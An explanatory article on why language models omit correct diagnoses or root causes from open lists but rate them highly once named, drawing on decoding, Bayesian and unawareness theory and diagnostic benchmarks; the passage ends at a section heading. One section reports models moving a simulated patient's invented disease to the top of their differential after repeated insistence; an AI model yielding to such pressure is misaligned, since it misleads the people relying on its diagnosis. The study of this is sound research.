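# Correct explanations that language models omit until prompted, in diagnosis and troubleshooting

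## What it means for a model to omit an explanation and then recognise it

People use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to find out why a patient is ill, why a program crashes, or why an experiment gave a strange result. Sometimes a model leaves the correct explanation out of its list of possible explanations but rates it highly as soon as somebody names it. A user who sees only the list has no way to notice the omission.

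In an invented case, a 41-year-old man has felt tired for three months. His legs ache, and large bruises have appeared on his thighs, though he remembers no injury. Blood tests show mild anaemia, a normal platelet count and normal clotting times. He lives alone and eats mostly toast, tea and tinned meat. A doctor types this into a model and asks for the five most likely diagnoses. The model lists acute leukaemia, vasculitis (inflammation of the blood vessels), a platelet function disorder, liver disease and the side effects of an unreported medicine.

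The man has scurvy, which is caused by a lack of vitamin C. The doctor opens a new conversation, pastes in the same text and asks the model to rate from 0 to 100 how likely scurvy is to be the cause. The model answers 80 and cites the diet and the normal clotting tests. It answers 35 when asked the same question about leukaemia, which was its first choice.

### The two measurements

The request for five diagnoses is an *open listing*, which asks a model for possible explanations without supplying any candidates. The question about scurvy is a *named rating*, which names an explanation and asks how likely or fitting it is. An *omission* occurs when the correct explanation is absent from the open listing. The *inclusion rate* is the share of cases in which the correct explanation appears anywhere in the listing. Longer lists have more room for the correct explanation, so the inclusion rate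 for ten-item lists is a poor guide to the rate for five-item lists.

In medicine, a *differential diagnosis* is the list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings, usually in order of likelihood. The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes how clinicians refine this list as information comes in. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* (Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues, 2026) points out that many evaluations of language models check whether the final diagnosis appears anywhere on the list, or how high it ranks.

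In software, the explanation people look for is usually the *root cause*, the fault that started a chain of failures. Suppose an online shop's checkout stops working because the payment service times out. The service times out because it has run out of database connections, and it has run out because somebody halved the connection limit an hour earlier. The changed limit is the root cause, so a model that lists only "payment service overloaded" has described a resulting failure and omitted the root cause.

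Philosophers call the step from an observation to something that would explain it *abduction*. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abduction in language models, divides abduction into generating hypotheses and selecting among them. Its example is someone who sees a browser error and suspects the Wi-Fi. The survey also treats evaluating one proposed hypothesis as a separate task, the one a model performs in the named rating. An open listing depends first on generation, since a model cannot rank a hypothesis it has not produced.

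### How a model writes a list

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025, *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*). According to *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026), each token normally comes from a single forward pass, which is one run of the text through the network. When a model writes the fourth diagnosis in a list, the first three are already part of its input.

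The simplest way to pick is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. More often the software samples, so that less probable tokens sometimes win. Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, write the step as a formula. The network gives each token *v* a score *z*(*v*), and the probability of picking it is

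*p*(*v*) = exp(*z*(*v*)/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*(*w*)/*T*),

where the sum runs over all tokens *w*, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how adventurous the sampling is. Say that at the start of a list item, with *T* = 1, the first token of "leukaemia" has a probability of 50% and the first token of "scurvy" 4%, a ratio of 12.5 to 1. At *T* = 0.5, the value in Shyr and colleagues' experiments, the ratio squares to about 156 to 1. They also restricted each pick to the 30 most probable tokens, which cuts everything below to zero. A diagnosis can thus have some probability inside the model and next to no chance of reaching the page.

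One listing without the right explanation is weak evidence that a model reliably omits it, because sampling makes repeated runs differ. The differences can be substantial, since one token can affect everything after it, as *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* notes. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Stability of Multimodal Large Language Models* had models read the same hand X-rays five times each. GPT-5 Pro was right in all five runs for 46.2% of cases and in none for 21.5%. For the remaining third, the result depended on the run. That test asked about fractures and not for lists of explanations, but lists can also vary between runs. If scurvy appears in one listing out of five, a tester who takes three listings will miss it about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

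Asking for five diagnoses at once also differs from asking five times for one. Independent samples all come from the same distribution, *p*(answer | prompt), whereas each item in a list also depends on the items before it, *p*(item *k* | prompt, items 1 to *k*−1). *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Fokkens and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on school mathematics problems and found more varied solutions in the lists. In diagnosis, earlier items could make an unusual disease more likely to appear by discouraging repetition, but a list that opens with leukaemia may also drift towards other blood disorders.

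A language model can carry information about later steps before it writes the first one. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found this in models trained to find paths between two points. So the right explanation could in principle influence a model's internal state without appearing in its text.

### Why rating a name is a different computation

In the named rating, the word "scurvy" is already in the input, so the network only has to relate it to the toast, the bruises and the clotting tests and produce a number. In the open listing, the network has to produce the word itself from the findings, and the word has to be chosen over every other way of continuing the list. The listing therefore depends on *p*("scurvy" | case, items so far), while the rating depends on *p*(high number | case, "scurvy"), and a model can have one high and the other low.

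The *generation-verification gap*, or generator-validator gap, is the difference between how well a model judges supplied answers and how well it produces its own. *RankAlign* (2025) measures it by pairing each open question with a yes/no question about one candidate answer, then checking whether the model's scores for the two agree across many candidates. *UQ* (2025) found that as models improved, their ability to validate answers to hard questions grew faster than their ability to generate them.

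Some of the gap between generating an answer and recognising it is expected even in a good model. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of naming a noble gas. A good judge should accept all seven correct answers with near certainty, but a generator cannot give each one a high probability because its probabilities must add up to one. Synonyms divide the total further. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" mean the same thing, but the more common phrase gets most of the probability. A low generation score therefore reflects both doubt about whether an answer is correct and the rarity of its name.

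Rodriguez and colleagues propose correcting for rarity by taking an answer's log-probability when the prompt requests a correct answer and subtracting its log-probability when the prompt requests an incorrect one. A name that is merely rare scores low in both cases, so the effect of rarity largely cancels. The invented ratings also show the asymmetry. The ratings of 80 for scurvy and 35 for leukaemia add up to 115, although two competing causes should share no more than 100, because asking about each cause separately doesn't limit the total.

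Researchers can also measure a model's support for a diagnosis without asking the model to write or rate it. Hirosawa and colleagues took 392 published case reports, added the words "The final diagnosis is" and computed how predictable each candidate diagnosis was as the next text. Their score, conditional perplexity, is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | case, earlier tokens)) for a diagnosis of *N* tokens *x*ᵢ, and a lower value means a more predictable name. GPT-4, Bard and LLaMA2 generated the lists of candidates, and a separate small model scored them. Correct diagnoses had a median score of 43.3, against 133.3 for wrong ones. But the correct diagnosis did not reliably score better than the strongest wrong candidate in the same list, and the problem with rare names still affects the score. The measure is rough, but it does show that a model can attach support to a diagnosis it never generated.

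### Four possible outcomes

Putting the two measurements together gives four outcomes for any case with a known answer.

| | Correct explanation rated high when named | Correct explanation rated low when named |
|---|---|---|
| **Listed** | List and rating agree, and the user gets the answer | The model offers the answer, then marks it down |
| **Omitted** | The scurvy case: missing from the list, rated high once named | Missing from the list and rated low as well |

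The lower-left cell shows omission followed by recognition. In most lower-right cases, the model lacks the relevant knowledge or misreads the evidence, so naming the answer does not help.

Sorting cases into the columns requires a definition of "high", and a fixed cut-off works poorly. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, asked nine models to rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5, and almost every leading diagnosis got a 4 or a 5. It is more reliable to ask the model the same question about the named explanation and the candidates it listed itself, then compare the scores. For example, scurvy's score of 80 is informative mainly because leukaemia scored 35.

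### Three readings and a rival

There are three ways to read a case in the lower-left cell. It may be a *generation failure*, where the model has the explanation and would judge it well, but its output process does not produce it. It may reflect *low prior belief*, where the model considers the explanation but gives it little probability before or despite the evidence. Or it may reflect *unawareness*, where the explanation is not among the possibilities the model is considering, so it has no probability, high or low. A single list and a single rating are consistent with all three readings, though the readings predict different results in further tests.

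Existing schemes for classifying errors only partly separate generation failure, low prior belief and unawareness. *MedEvo* (2026), a system for improving medical reasoning, has one code for an "omitted candidate", another for candidates in the wrong order because of misjudged evidence or priors, and a separate family of codes for gaps in knowledge. The ordering code resembles low prior belief, but the "omitted candidate" code covers both generation failure and unawareness, because the output looks the same in either case.

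Before accepting any of the three, a researcher has to rule out a *suggestion effect*, a rise in a hypothesis's rating caused by naming it, whether or not it is correct. The model might have given 80 to anything the doctor mentioned. In Manoranjan and colleagues' experiments, a simulated patient insisted over three turns on having a disease that the researchers had made up. Gemma-3-27B moved the fictitious disease to the top of its list in 50.0% of conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. Insisting over three turns puts more pressure on a model than asking one neutral question, so these figures probably overstate the effect on an ordinary named rating. But they show that the same high rating can be much weaker evidence from one model than from another. The standard check is to name a *foil*, a plausible but wrong hypothesis, in the same way. For the bruised man, the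 foil could be Cushing's syndrome, an excess of the hormone cortisol that also causes bruising and fatigue.

Multiple-choice results call for the same caution. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, gave seven models 1,035 diagnostic cases with and without answer options, and average accuracy was 76.9% with them and 57.0% without. It is tempting to put the whole difference down to recognition. But a model can also reach the right option by eliminating the others, and models tend to pick something from whatever menu they get. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) includes 18 cases whose true diagnosis was missing from the options. When the menu also offered "None of the above", GPT-6 Luna chose it in 4 of the 18, Microsoft-Decision-1 in 3 and a model named Laya in 9. No other model chose it even once. (Laya's 9 are less impressive than they look, since it also chose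 "None of the above" in 32 of 52 cases where a listed option was correct.)

### Missing evidence and missed synonyms

Two other things look like an omission in the data but have little to do with how the model searches for explanations. One is a case description that lacks the evidence. Without the sentence about toast and tea, a list that leaves out scurvy is quite reasonable. If the model then rated scurvy highly when asked about it, there would be reason to suspect that naming scurvy in the prompt had influenced the rating, since so little in the text points to it specifically.

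In *EarlyDx*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check 242,729 recorded emergency diagnoses against what each patient's file contained at admission. Of these diagnoses, 30.4% had no basis in the file, for instance because laboratory cultures came back later or another hospital had done the scan. A benchmark that counted them as omissions would penalise a model for lacking information that was not in the file.

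The other lookalike is a correct answer that the grader misses because of its wording. If the model listed "vitamin C deficiency" and the grader searched for "scurvy", the grader would record an omission, and the named rating would be high because the model had already listed the diagnosis. This error is especially awkward because it turns upper-left cases into lower-left ones.

Simple text matching often mistakes a reworded diagnosis for a different one. Manoranjan and colleagues mapped diagnoses to a medical thesaurus and compared names without an entry by similarity in meaning. If they had compared those names as text instead, GPT-5.6 Luna would have appeared to change its leading diagnosis 22.2 percentage points more often on one set of difficult cases, purely because of rewording. In *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026), a benchmark of emergency chest-pain cases, the best word-overlap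 measure correlated at 0.53 with the quality of diagnosis lists, compared with 0.74 for a language model acting as judge.

Such judges also make errors, both rejecting valid matches and accepting invalid ones. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) describes a judge that treated clinically equivalent terms as mismatches, which would inflate a count of omissions. Fang and colleagues had two resident physicians review 70 diagnoses that their judge had scored. The judge rarely missed a valid match, but the physicians confirmed only 68.7% of the matches it had accepted, and accepting invalid matches hides omissions.

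Some answers are right but too vague. In one case in *MamaReason* (2026), a model gave "postpartum hemorrhage due to coagulopathy" (bleeding after childbirth because the blood fails to clot) in its reasoning, but only "postpartum hemorrhage" in its later answer. The grading accepted only the more specific diagnosis. Whether this counts as an omission depends on whether the missing words would have changed the treatment, and a clinician should decide that before anyone counts omissions.

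## Three readings of an omission and what each predicts

Suppose the case description contained the evidence and the grader read the list correctly, but the model still left out scurvy and then rated it 80 when the doctor named it. The list and the rating contradict each other on two fairly mild assumptions, that the model listed the five diagnoses it gave the highest probabilities and that only one of the six diagnoses can be the cause. Scurvy was then no more probable than any of the five, and the six probabilities add up to at most 1, so scurvy had at most a one in six chance, or about 17%.

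One of the assumptions must be false. The list may not have reflected the model's probabilities, which would be generation failure. The rating may not have been a probability, in which case a score of 80 is compatible with low prior belief. Or the probabilities may have changed once the prompt included the word "scurvy", as they would if scurvy had not been among the possibilities before.

### Some notation

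Let *e* be the evidence in the case description and *h* the correct hypothesis. The listing rate *L*(*h*) is the share of repeated open listings that include *h*, and *R*(*h*) is the named rating of *h*. Testers can measure both. The other two terms are theoretical. *H* is the set of hypotheses under consideration, and *P*(*h* | *e*) is the model's probability for *h* given the evidence, which is defined only if *h* is in *H*.

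| Reading | Is *h* in *H*? | Probability of *h* given *e* | Why *L*(*h*) is low | Why *R*(*h*) is high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Generation failure** | Yes | High | The output process does not produce *h* | The rating reports the probability |
| **Low prior belief** | Yes | Low | More probable hypotheses fill the list | The rating reports something else, such as fit |
| **Unawareness** | No | None | Nothing brings *h* up | Naming *h* adds it to *H*, where it gets a probability |

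It is unclear what *P* would be in a language model. Two candidates are the probability of the next words and the confidence figure a model prints on request. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, distinguishes both from a probability over states of the world. In Dixon's example, one prompt about a patient gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15, while a rewording with the same information gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The most probable phrase changes, but the two phrases mean the same thing and their probabilities total 0.60 both times. That total is still a probability of wording, which calibration might convert into a 0.51 probability that the patient's condition is urgent. In Dixon's experiments, probabilities derived from the models' wording did better than the confidence figures the same models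 printed, which is a reason not to treat *R* as a direct reading of *P*.

Floridi and colleagues argue that language models produce text from learned associations and perform no abduction. The notation can be used whether or not they are right. *P* can stand for whatever number best accounts for how a model's outputs treat *h* across many questions about one case, and *H* for the hypotheses that affect those outputs before anyone names them.

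### Why naming should leave a low probability alone

The standard Bayesian rule for learning is conditionalisation: after learning that *A* is true, a reasoner's new probability for any *B* should equal the old *P*(*B* | *A*). Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, describe the rule as conservative, because it holds fixed every probability that the new information does not directly affect. In a named rating, the new information is *n*, the fact that the prompt mentions *h*. Bayes' theorem gives

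*P*(*h* | *e*, *n*) = *P*(*h* | *e*) × *P*(*n* | *h*, *e*) / *P*(*n* | *e*).

If the doctor would have been just as likely to ask about scurvy for a patient without it, the last fraction is 1 and the probability does not change. A coherent reasoner who had put scurvy at 3% would still put it at 3% after reading the question.

In practice a doctor's question does carry some information, because doctors tend to ask about scurvy when something has made them think of it. But going from one sixth to 80% means going from odds of 1:5 to odds of 4:1, so the question would have to be at least 20 times as probable when scurvy was the cause as when it was not. From a starting point of 3%, the factor is about 130. (Testers can make naming informative by accident. If half of the hypotheses they name are correct, a model that has picked up the pattern has good reason to start near 50%.)

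The argument also assumes that the reasoner has worked out what the evidence implies for every hypothesis. A reasoner could save computation by picking candidates by their priors and weighing the evidence only for those. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, scurvy could fail this screen even if the toast, the bruises and the clotting tests favoured it by 4,000 to 1, which would have raised its probability to 80%. A question about scurvy would then lead the reasoner to do the calculation it had skipped. The low prior does explain this omission, but the reasoner isn't coherent, and the evidence it already had supported a high probability. For a user, such a case is closer to generation failure than to a considered judgement that scurvy is unlikely.

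### High fit, low probability

Low prior belief could still explain the omission if the named rating measures how well *h* fits the evidence. Floridi and colleagues explain that the posterior *P*(*h* | *e*) is proportional to the likelihood *P*(*e* | *h*) times the prior *P*(*h*). The likelihood measures fit, or how strongly one would expect these findings if *h* were true. A hypothesis can therefore fit extremely well and still be improbable because its prior is low.

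For example, a rare disease might have a prior of 0.001 and a fit of 0.9, and a common one a prior of 0.2 and a fit of 0.3.

- Rare disease: 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009
- Common disease: 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06
- Rare disease's share of the total: 0.0009 / 0.0609 ≈ 0.015

If the patient has one of the two diseases, the probability that it is the rare one is about 1.5%, even though the rare disease fits the findings three times as well. A model that left the rare disease off a short list in favour of the common one would therefore have ranked them correctly, and it could also correctly rate the rare disease 90 for how well it explains the findings. For the two to become equally probable, a further test would have to give a result about 67 times as probable under the rare disease as under the common one.

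The wording of the question therefore matters a great deal. "How consistent are these findings with scurvy?" is about fit, while "How likely is scurvy to be the cause?" is about probability. But people can easily answer the second question as though it were about fit, and a model trained on their writing may do the same. If the ratings for scurvy and leukaemia both measured fit, it would not be surprising that they total more than 100.

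Some philosophers think that choosing the best explanation is just choosing the most probable one. But Igor Douven, whose work Floridi and colleagues discuss, holds that the favoured explanation gets a bonus on top of its likelihood and prior. If human writing reflects such a bonus, models may have learned it, and their rating of an explanation could then exceed its probability even when the question is perfectly clear.

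A tester can avoid much of this problem by asking for frequencies, such as how many of 1,000 patients with exactly these findings have scurvy and how many have leukaemia. A model with a low probability for scurvy should give a small number for it. An answer of 700 would be evidence against low prior belief as the explanation for the omission.

### Not having a possibility in mind

Unawareness is harder to express formally, because an ordinary probability function covers a fixed set of states and gives a number to every hypothesis about them. Even a probability of zero is a belief about the hypothesis. Schipper (2009) uses choices to distinguish unawareness from assigning zero probability. Someone is unaware of an event if and only if both the event and its negation are "null" in their choices, which roughly means that nothing at stake on either affects what they choose. Someone certain that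 the patient does not have scurvy would bet against it, whereas someone unaware of scurvy has no attitude to the bet.

Economists used to hope that a modest change to the standard model would make room for unawareness. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that three reasonable-looking axioms rule it out:

- **Plausibility.** Someone unaware of *E* does not know *E*, and does not know that they do not know it.
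- **KU introspection.** Nobody knows that they are unaware of a particular *E*.
- **AU introspection.** Someone unaware of *E* is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Standard models also assume that people know every tautology, meaning everything that is true in all states. Suppose a person is unaware of *E*, and let *U* be the statement "this person is unaware of *E*". The person is unaware of *U*, by AU introspection, and so does not know that they do not know *U*, by plausibility. But KU introspection makes "they do not know *U*" true in every state, so the person should know it. This contradiction means that nobody in such a model is ever unaware of anything. Other standard assumptions about knowledge imply that a person who is unaware of one thing knows nothing at all.

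Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to using states to describe both how the world might be and how the person thinks it might be. If the person is unaware of scurvy, "this is scurvy" should be neither true nor false in the states they consider possible. The set *H* follows the same idea, in that the tester's list of hypotheses includes *h* and the model's may not.

Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, reply that Dekel and colleagues' proof does not establish what its title claims. The proof requires the axioms to hold in every state, including states included only to represent what the person thinks possible. Dekel and colleagues' own remedy lets the laws of logic fail in such states, so it is odd to insist on the axioms there. Fritz and Lederman impose the axioms only in states that describe a real situation, and they construct a three-state example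 with genuine unawareness.

They also distinguish attending to a possibility from having the concepts to conceive of it and from being able to process it, which may be impossible for a very long logical formula. In the Sherlock Holmes story, Inspector Gregory understands what it means for the dog to have done nothing in the night, but he doesn't attend to that possibility until Holmes brings it up. People can also know something without attending to it. They know that the universe contains more than four stars, for example, but seldom have the question in mind, so Fritz and Lederman doubt that plausibility holds for attention.

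Dekel and colleagues give the example of a doctor in the 1940s, who was unaware of AIDS in the stronger, conceptual sense. They note that if asked what AIDS was, she would have known that she did not know. Hearing the name would not have enabled her to diagnose it.

In the scurvy case, the model cited the diet and the clotting tests after reading only one word, which is strong evidence that it already had the concept. That leaves inattention, where the model has the concept but nothing leads it to apply it to the case. A missing concept is more plausible for anything newer than the training data, such as a bug introduced in last week's release of a software library. The tester would then have to describe the fault as well as name it.

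Inattention closely resembles generation failure. In Fritz and Lederman's version of decision theory, a person has probabilities for a wide range of events but uses only some of them in a given choice, so someone with a stored probability for scurvy may not use it in today's diagnosis. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count someone as aware of a possibility only if they could factor it into the decision without further evidence or reflection. By this definition, people who lack a concept and people who are merely absent-minded are both unaware, and Steele and Stefánsson think the line between the two is far from sharp. Inattention still differs from generation failure because *h* has not yet affected the assessment of the case, whereas in generation failure it has but is left out of the written answer.

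### What happens to the old probabilities

Conditionalisation cannot bring a new hypothesis into *H*, because there is no earlier *P*(*h*) to update. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for this situation. The new possibility takes probability from all the old ones in proportion, so for any two old possibilities *a* and *b*

*P*⁺(*a*) / *P*⁺(*b*) = *P*(*a*) / *P*(*b*),

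where *P*⁺ is the probability after the addition. Say leukaemia stood at 0.50, vasculitis at 0.25 and the other three diagnoses at 0.25 together. If scurvy enters at 0.80, these figures shrink to 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, and leukaemia is still twice as probable as vasculitis.

The theory does not determine the 0.80. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this and compare it to how ordinary Bayesian theory leaves the prior open. This makes unawareness harder to test, because no single rating can refute it.

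Karni and Vierø treat the discovery of a link between familiar things as a separate case. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever, but assigned zero probability to a connection. Ordinary conditionalisation can never raise a probability from zero, so Karni and Vierø apply the same proportional rule here. Software faults often involve a missed link of this kind. An engineer may know that somebody halved the connection limit and that the checkout is failing, but never connect the two.

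Steele and Stefánsson accept that old ratios often hold, but deny that rationality always requires them to. In one counterexample, somebody sees their partner, who claimed to be working late, enter their best friend's house, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they might be planning a surprise party. An affair now seems less probable relative to a warm friendship, although both possibilities were already under consideration. Similarly, if somebody suggested that heavy drinking lay behind the bruised man's poor diet, liver disease could become more probable relative to vasculitis.

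One could defend the rule by splitting such cases into two steps, growth in awareness that keeps the ratios, then ordinary learning that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find this ad hoc, because nothing seems to prompt the second step. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, proposes a different division, in which a reasoner first revises the set of possibilities and then extends probabilities to it. Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, add that discovering a gap in one's understanding can itself be informative. For example, someone who thought another person was behaving irrationally may reconsider after learning of a fact they had missed, since the behaviour may have had a reason. According to Schipper (2025), even a slight lack of confidence in one's prior can make one's updating appear to depart from Karni and Vierø's rule.

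A change in the ratios is therefore more informative than no change. The ratios would stay the same if a coherent reasoner had been considering scurvy all along, but also if a suggestible one simply moved scurvy up. A reasoner who had already taken *h* into account, however, has no reason to reassess liver disease against vasculitis when somebody mentions *h*. The tester still needs repeated runs and foils, since a suggestible model might change all its rankings after any question.

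### Something not on the list

A careful diagnostician can leave room for unknown causes by adding a *catch-all hypothesis*, "something not on this list". The probability assigned to it is the *residual probability*. With a catch-all in place, naming scurvy only divides "something else" into scurvy and whatever is still unnamed, and ordinary probability theory applies again. If the catch-all held 10%, scurvy cannot get more than 10% without new evidence, so a model that states a residual of 10% and then gives scurvy 80% has also taken probability from the diagnoses already on the list.

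Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a catch-all covering every other way the world might be is coherent from the reasoner's point of view. To define it, the reasoner would need some grasp of all the possibilities, including those they cannot articulate. Steele and Stefánsson do allow a subjective catch-all, which stands for whatever a person suspects they have left out. Halpern and Piermont similarly use "shadow propositions", which are placeholders for things the reasoner is unaware of. A newly discovered proposition can take the place of one. In practice, a catch-all still has no definite fit, because nobody can say how probable large bruises are given "something else".

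One way to judge how big the residual should be is to look at the history of science. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher of science P. Kyle Stanford points out that scientists often arrive at a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among the candidates. He argues that past scientists repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that their evidence supported about as well as the theories they held, and that later scientists accepted. By this argument, present scientists probably face *unconceived alternatives* too.

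Testers can count how often a language model omits the right diagnosis instead of relying on the historical argument. If a model's five-item lists include the right diagnosis in 80% of comparable cases, the probability it gives to diagnoses not on the list should average about 20%.

A well-calibrated average does not show that the model can distinguish incomplete lists from complete ones. In generation failure, the probability of an unlisted *h* belongs in the residual, so a coherent model that has listed only wrong diagnoses should leave a large residual. An unaware model may routinely state a sensible 20%, but it has no basis for assigning more to this case than to another. Testers should therefore check whether, among cases of similar difficulty, the residual is larger when the correct answer is missing. They should also avoid giving examples of what "something else" might include, because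 according to support theory, spelling out the contents of a hypothesis tends to raise its judged probability.

### Telling the readings apart

The easiest test is to ask the same question repeatedly. If *h* never appears in 100 runs, the model probably lists it less than 3% of the time. But a low rate is consistent with both generation failure and low prior belief, so the tester also has to check where *h* ranks when it does appear.

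A category cue narrows the search without naming *h*. If *h* is scurvy, for instance, the prompt could ask for at least one nutritional cause. This should lead the model to list scurvy if the omission came from generation failure or inattention, but not if the model lacks the concept. If the omission came from low prior belief, the model will list scurvy but still give it a low probability. Because the prompt never mentions scurvy, a high rating after the cue is also harder to attribute to suggestion. A cue for an irrelevant category, such as hormonal causes, would show whether the model gives a higher rating to any explanation it has just been made to write.

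Naming foils guards against suggestion, but it cannot separate generation failure from unawareness, since both predict that scurvy will score far above the foils.

The best evidence about whether *h* was in *H* comes from what the model does before anyone names *h*, such as which tests it would order. A test discriminates between *h* and a rival when its results have very different probabilities under the two. A full blood count is useful for many conditions, but a vitamin C level is useful for little besides scurvy, so a request for one suggests that scurvy was influencing the output even if the model never mentioned it. A model with a low prior for scurvy may make the same request, since a cheap test for a treatable disease may be worth ordering at a probability of 1.5%. The tester also needs a baseline for how often the model orders a vitamin C level for similar patients who do not have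 scurvy. Testers can also look for scurvy's influence before the model produces any output by using probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations.

The predictions below assume that the model's answers are coherent and that foils have ruled out a suggestion effect.

| Test | Generation failure | Low prior belief | Unawareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **More samples** | *h* appears occasionally and gets a high probability when it does | *h* appears occasionally, low on the list and with a low probability | *h* stays absent or almost absent |
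| **Category cue** | *h* appears and gets a high probability | *h* appears and gets a low probability | *h* appears and can get a high probability, unless the concept is missing |
| **Asking for residual probability** | Large when *h* is missing from the list | Can be small, but no smaller than the probability of *h* | Does not track whether *h* is missing |
| **Naming *h* beside foils** | *h* gets a much higher probability than the foils | *h* may score high on fit, but its probability stays low | *h* can get a much higher probability than the foils |
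| **Checking whether old ratios hold** | They hold | They hold | They hold if *h* has no bearing on the pair, and may shift if it does |
| **Tests ordered before *h* is named** | Often discriminate *h* from its rivals | Discriminate *h* if the test is cheap or missing *h* would be dangerous | Discriminate *h* no more often than in similar cases without it |

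## How often the right diagnosis is missing from a model's list

In published studies, the share of cases in which a model's list includes the correct diagnosis ranges from about a quarter to more than 90%. Most of this variation comes from how hard the cases are and how much of each case the model is given. A rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the source of the cases, the length of the list and the grading rule.

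Older studies show that how often the correct diagnosis is missing depends heavily on the cases. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Differential-Diagnosis Lists Generated by Generative Pretrained Transformer 3 Chatbot*, the chatbot's ten-item lists included the correct diagnosis for over 90% of short written cases about common complaints, and its five-item lists did so for over 80%. GPT-4 was a much stronger model, but in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models* its lists included the correct diagnosis for only 31.7% of 104 complex cases. Its rate rose to 71.2% when any diagnosis from the right chapter of ICD-10 counted. ICD-10 is a standard catalogue of diseases, and one chapter can cover a whole body system. The diagnoses in GPT-4's lists also tended to cluster. On average, 2.4 diagnoses in a list shared a chapter, but only 1.4 came from the chapter of the correct diagnosis.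 This is consistent with the concern that a list starting with leukaemia will tend to continue with other blood disorders.

### Lists from partial and fuller information

Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, measured how often models listed the correct diagnosis as they received more information about a case. They used 377 clinicopathological conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, difficult teaching cases in which an expert reasons towards a diagnosis in front of colleagues. They divided each case into events, such as the months a patient spent at home before admission, and asked two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4o, for ten diagnoses after each event. After the first event, o3 listed the correct diagnosis in 27% of cases and GPT-4o in 24%. By the fifth, these figures had risen by 28 percentage points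 for o3 and 15 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 graded the lists, and its grades matched physicians' grades on 86% of the 1,467 lists that physicians had also graded.

Nearly three-quarters of o3's first lists lacked the correct diagnosis, but many may have been reasonable given so little evidence. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) recommends grading a list on the information available at the time rather than on the diagnosis confirmed later. It gives the lowest score to a list that misses a critical diagnosis when there was already evidence for it. Grading this way takes more work because someone has to decide what the evidence supported at each stage.

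The emergency benchmark by Li and colleagues comes close to this standard. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result of any model, finding 83% of the recorded diagnoses that had a basis in the patient's file at admission and missing about one in six. It listed many diagnoses, most of which did not match the record. Models without special training averaged between 1.76 and 6.0 diagnoses per patient, compared with about 1.4 in the record and 2.6 from a human clinician. Li and colleagues also trained a model on the task. It listed only about 1.2 diagnoses per patient and had the best precision, but it found fewer of the recorded diagnoses than Claude did. Training a model to match final records can therefore make omissions more common. The records contain only diagnoses that the hospital coded for billing, so a model is penalized for listing a possibility that doctors sensibly considered and then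 ruled out.

Most of these rates come from one list per case. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) describes a test that would be more useful for studying omission, because it can distinguish a model that never produces a diagnosis from one that produces it on the third try. A model attempts each of 302 conference cases repeatedly, listing at most seven diagnoses per attempt, and is scored on the share of a human-written differential that it recovers across all attempts.

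The most informative results for rare diseases come from CaBot, a system that Buckley and colleagues built to write differentials in the style of an expert. In this experiment, it ran on GPT-5.4 and could search a database of medical abstracts up to 25 times. It wrote differentials for 72 patients based on their doctors' referral letters to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US research programme for people whose illness remains unexplained after extensive testing. A genetic counsellor compared each differential with the network's diagnosis or, if there was none, its leading hypothesis. CaBot named the specific disease or causal gene for 46 patients (63.9%) and ranked it first for 35.

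| Model | Cases | List length | What counted as a match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **o3** | 377 conference cases, first event only | Ten | Final diagnosis, judged by GPT-4.1 | 27% of cases |
| **GPT-4o** | The same | Ten | The same | 24% of cases |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | Emergency patients at admission | Not fixed | Recorded diagnoses with support in the file | 83% of diagnoses |
| **CaBot with GPT-5.4** | 72 referral letters | Not fixed | Specific disease or gene, judged by a genetic counsellor | 63.9% of cases |
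| **CaBot with GPT-5.4** | The 26 letters that do not mention the diagnosis | Not fixed | The same | 30.8% of cases |

### Referral letters with and without the diagnosis

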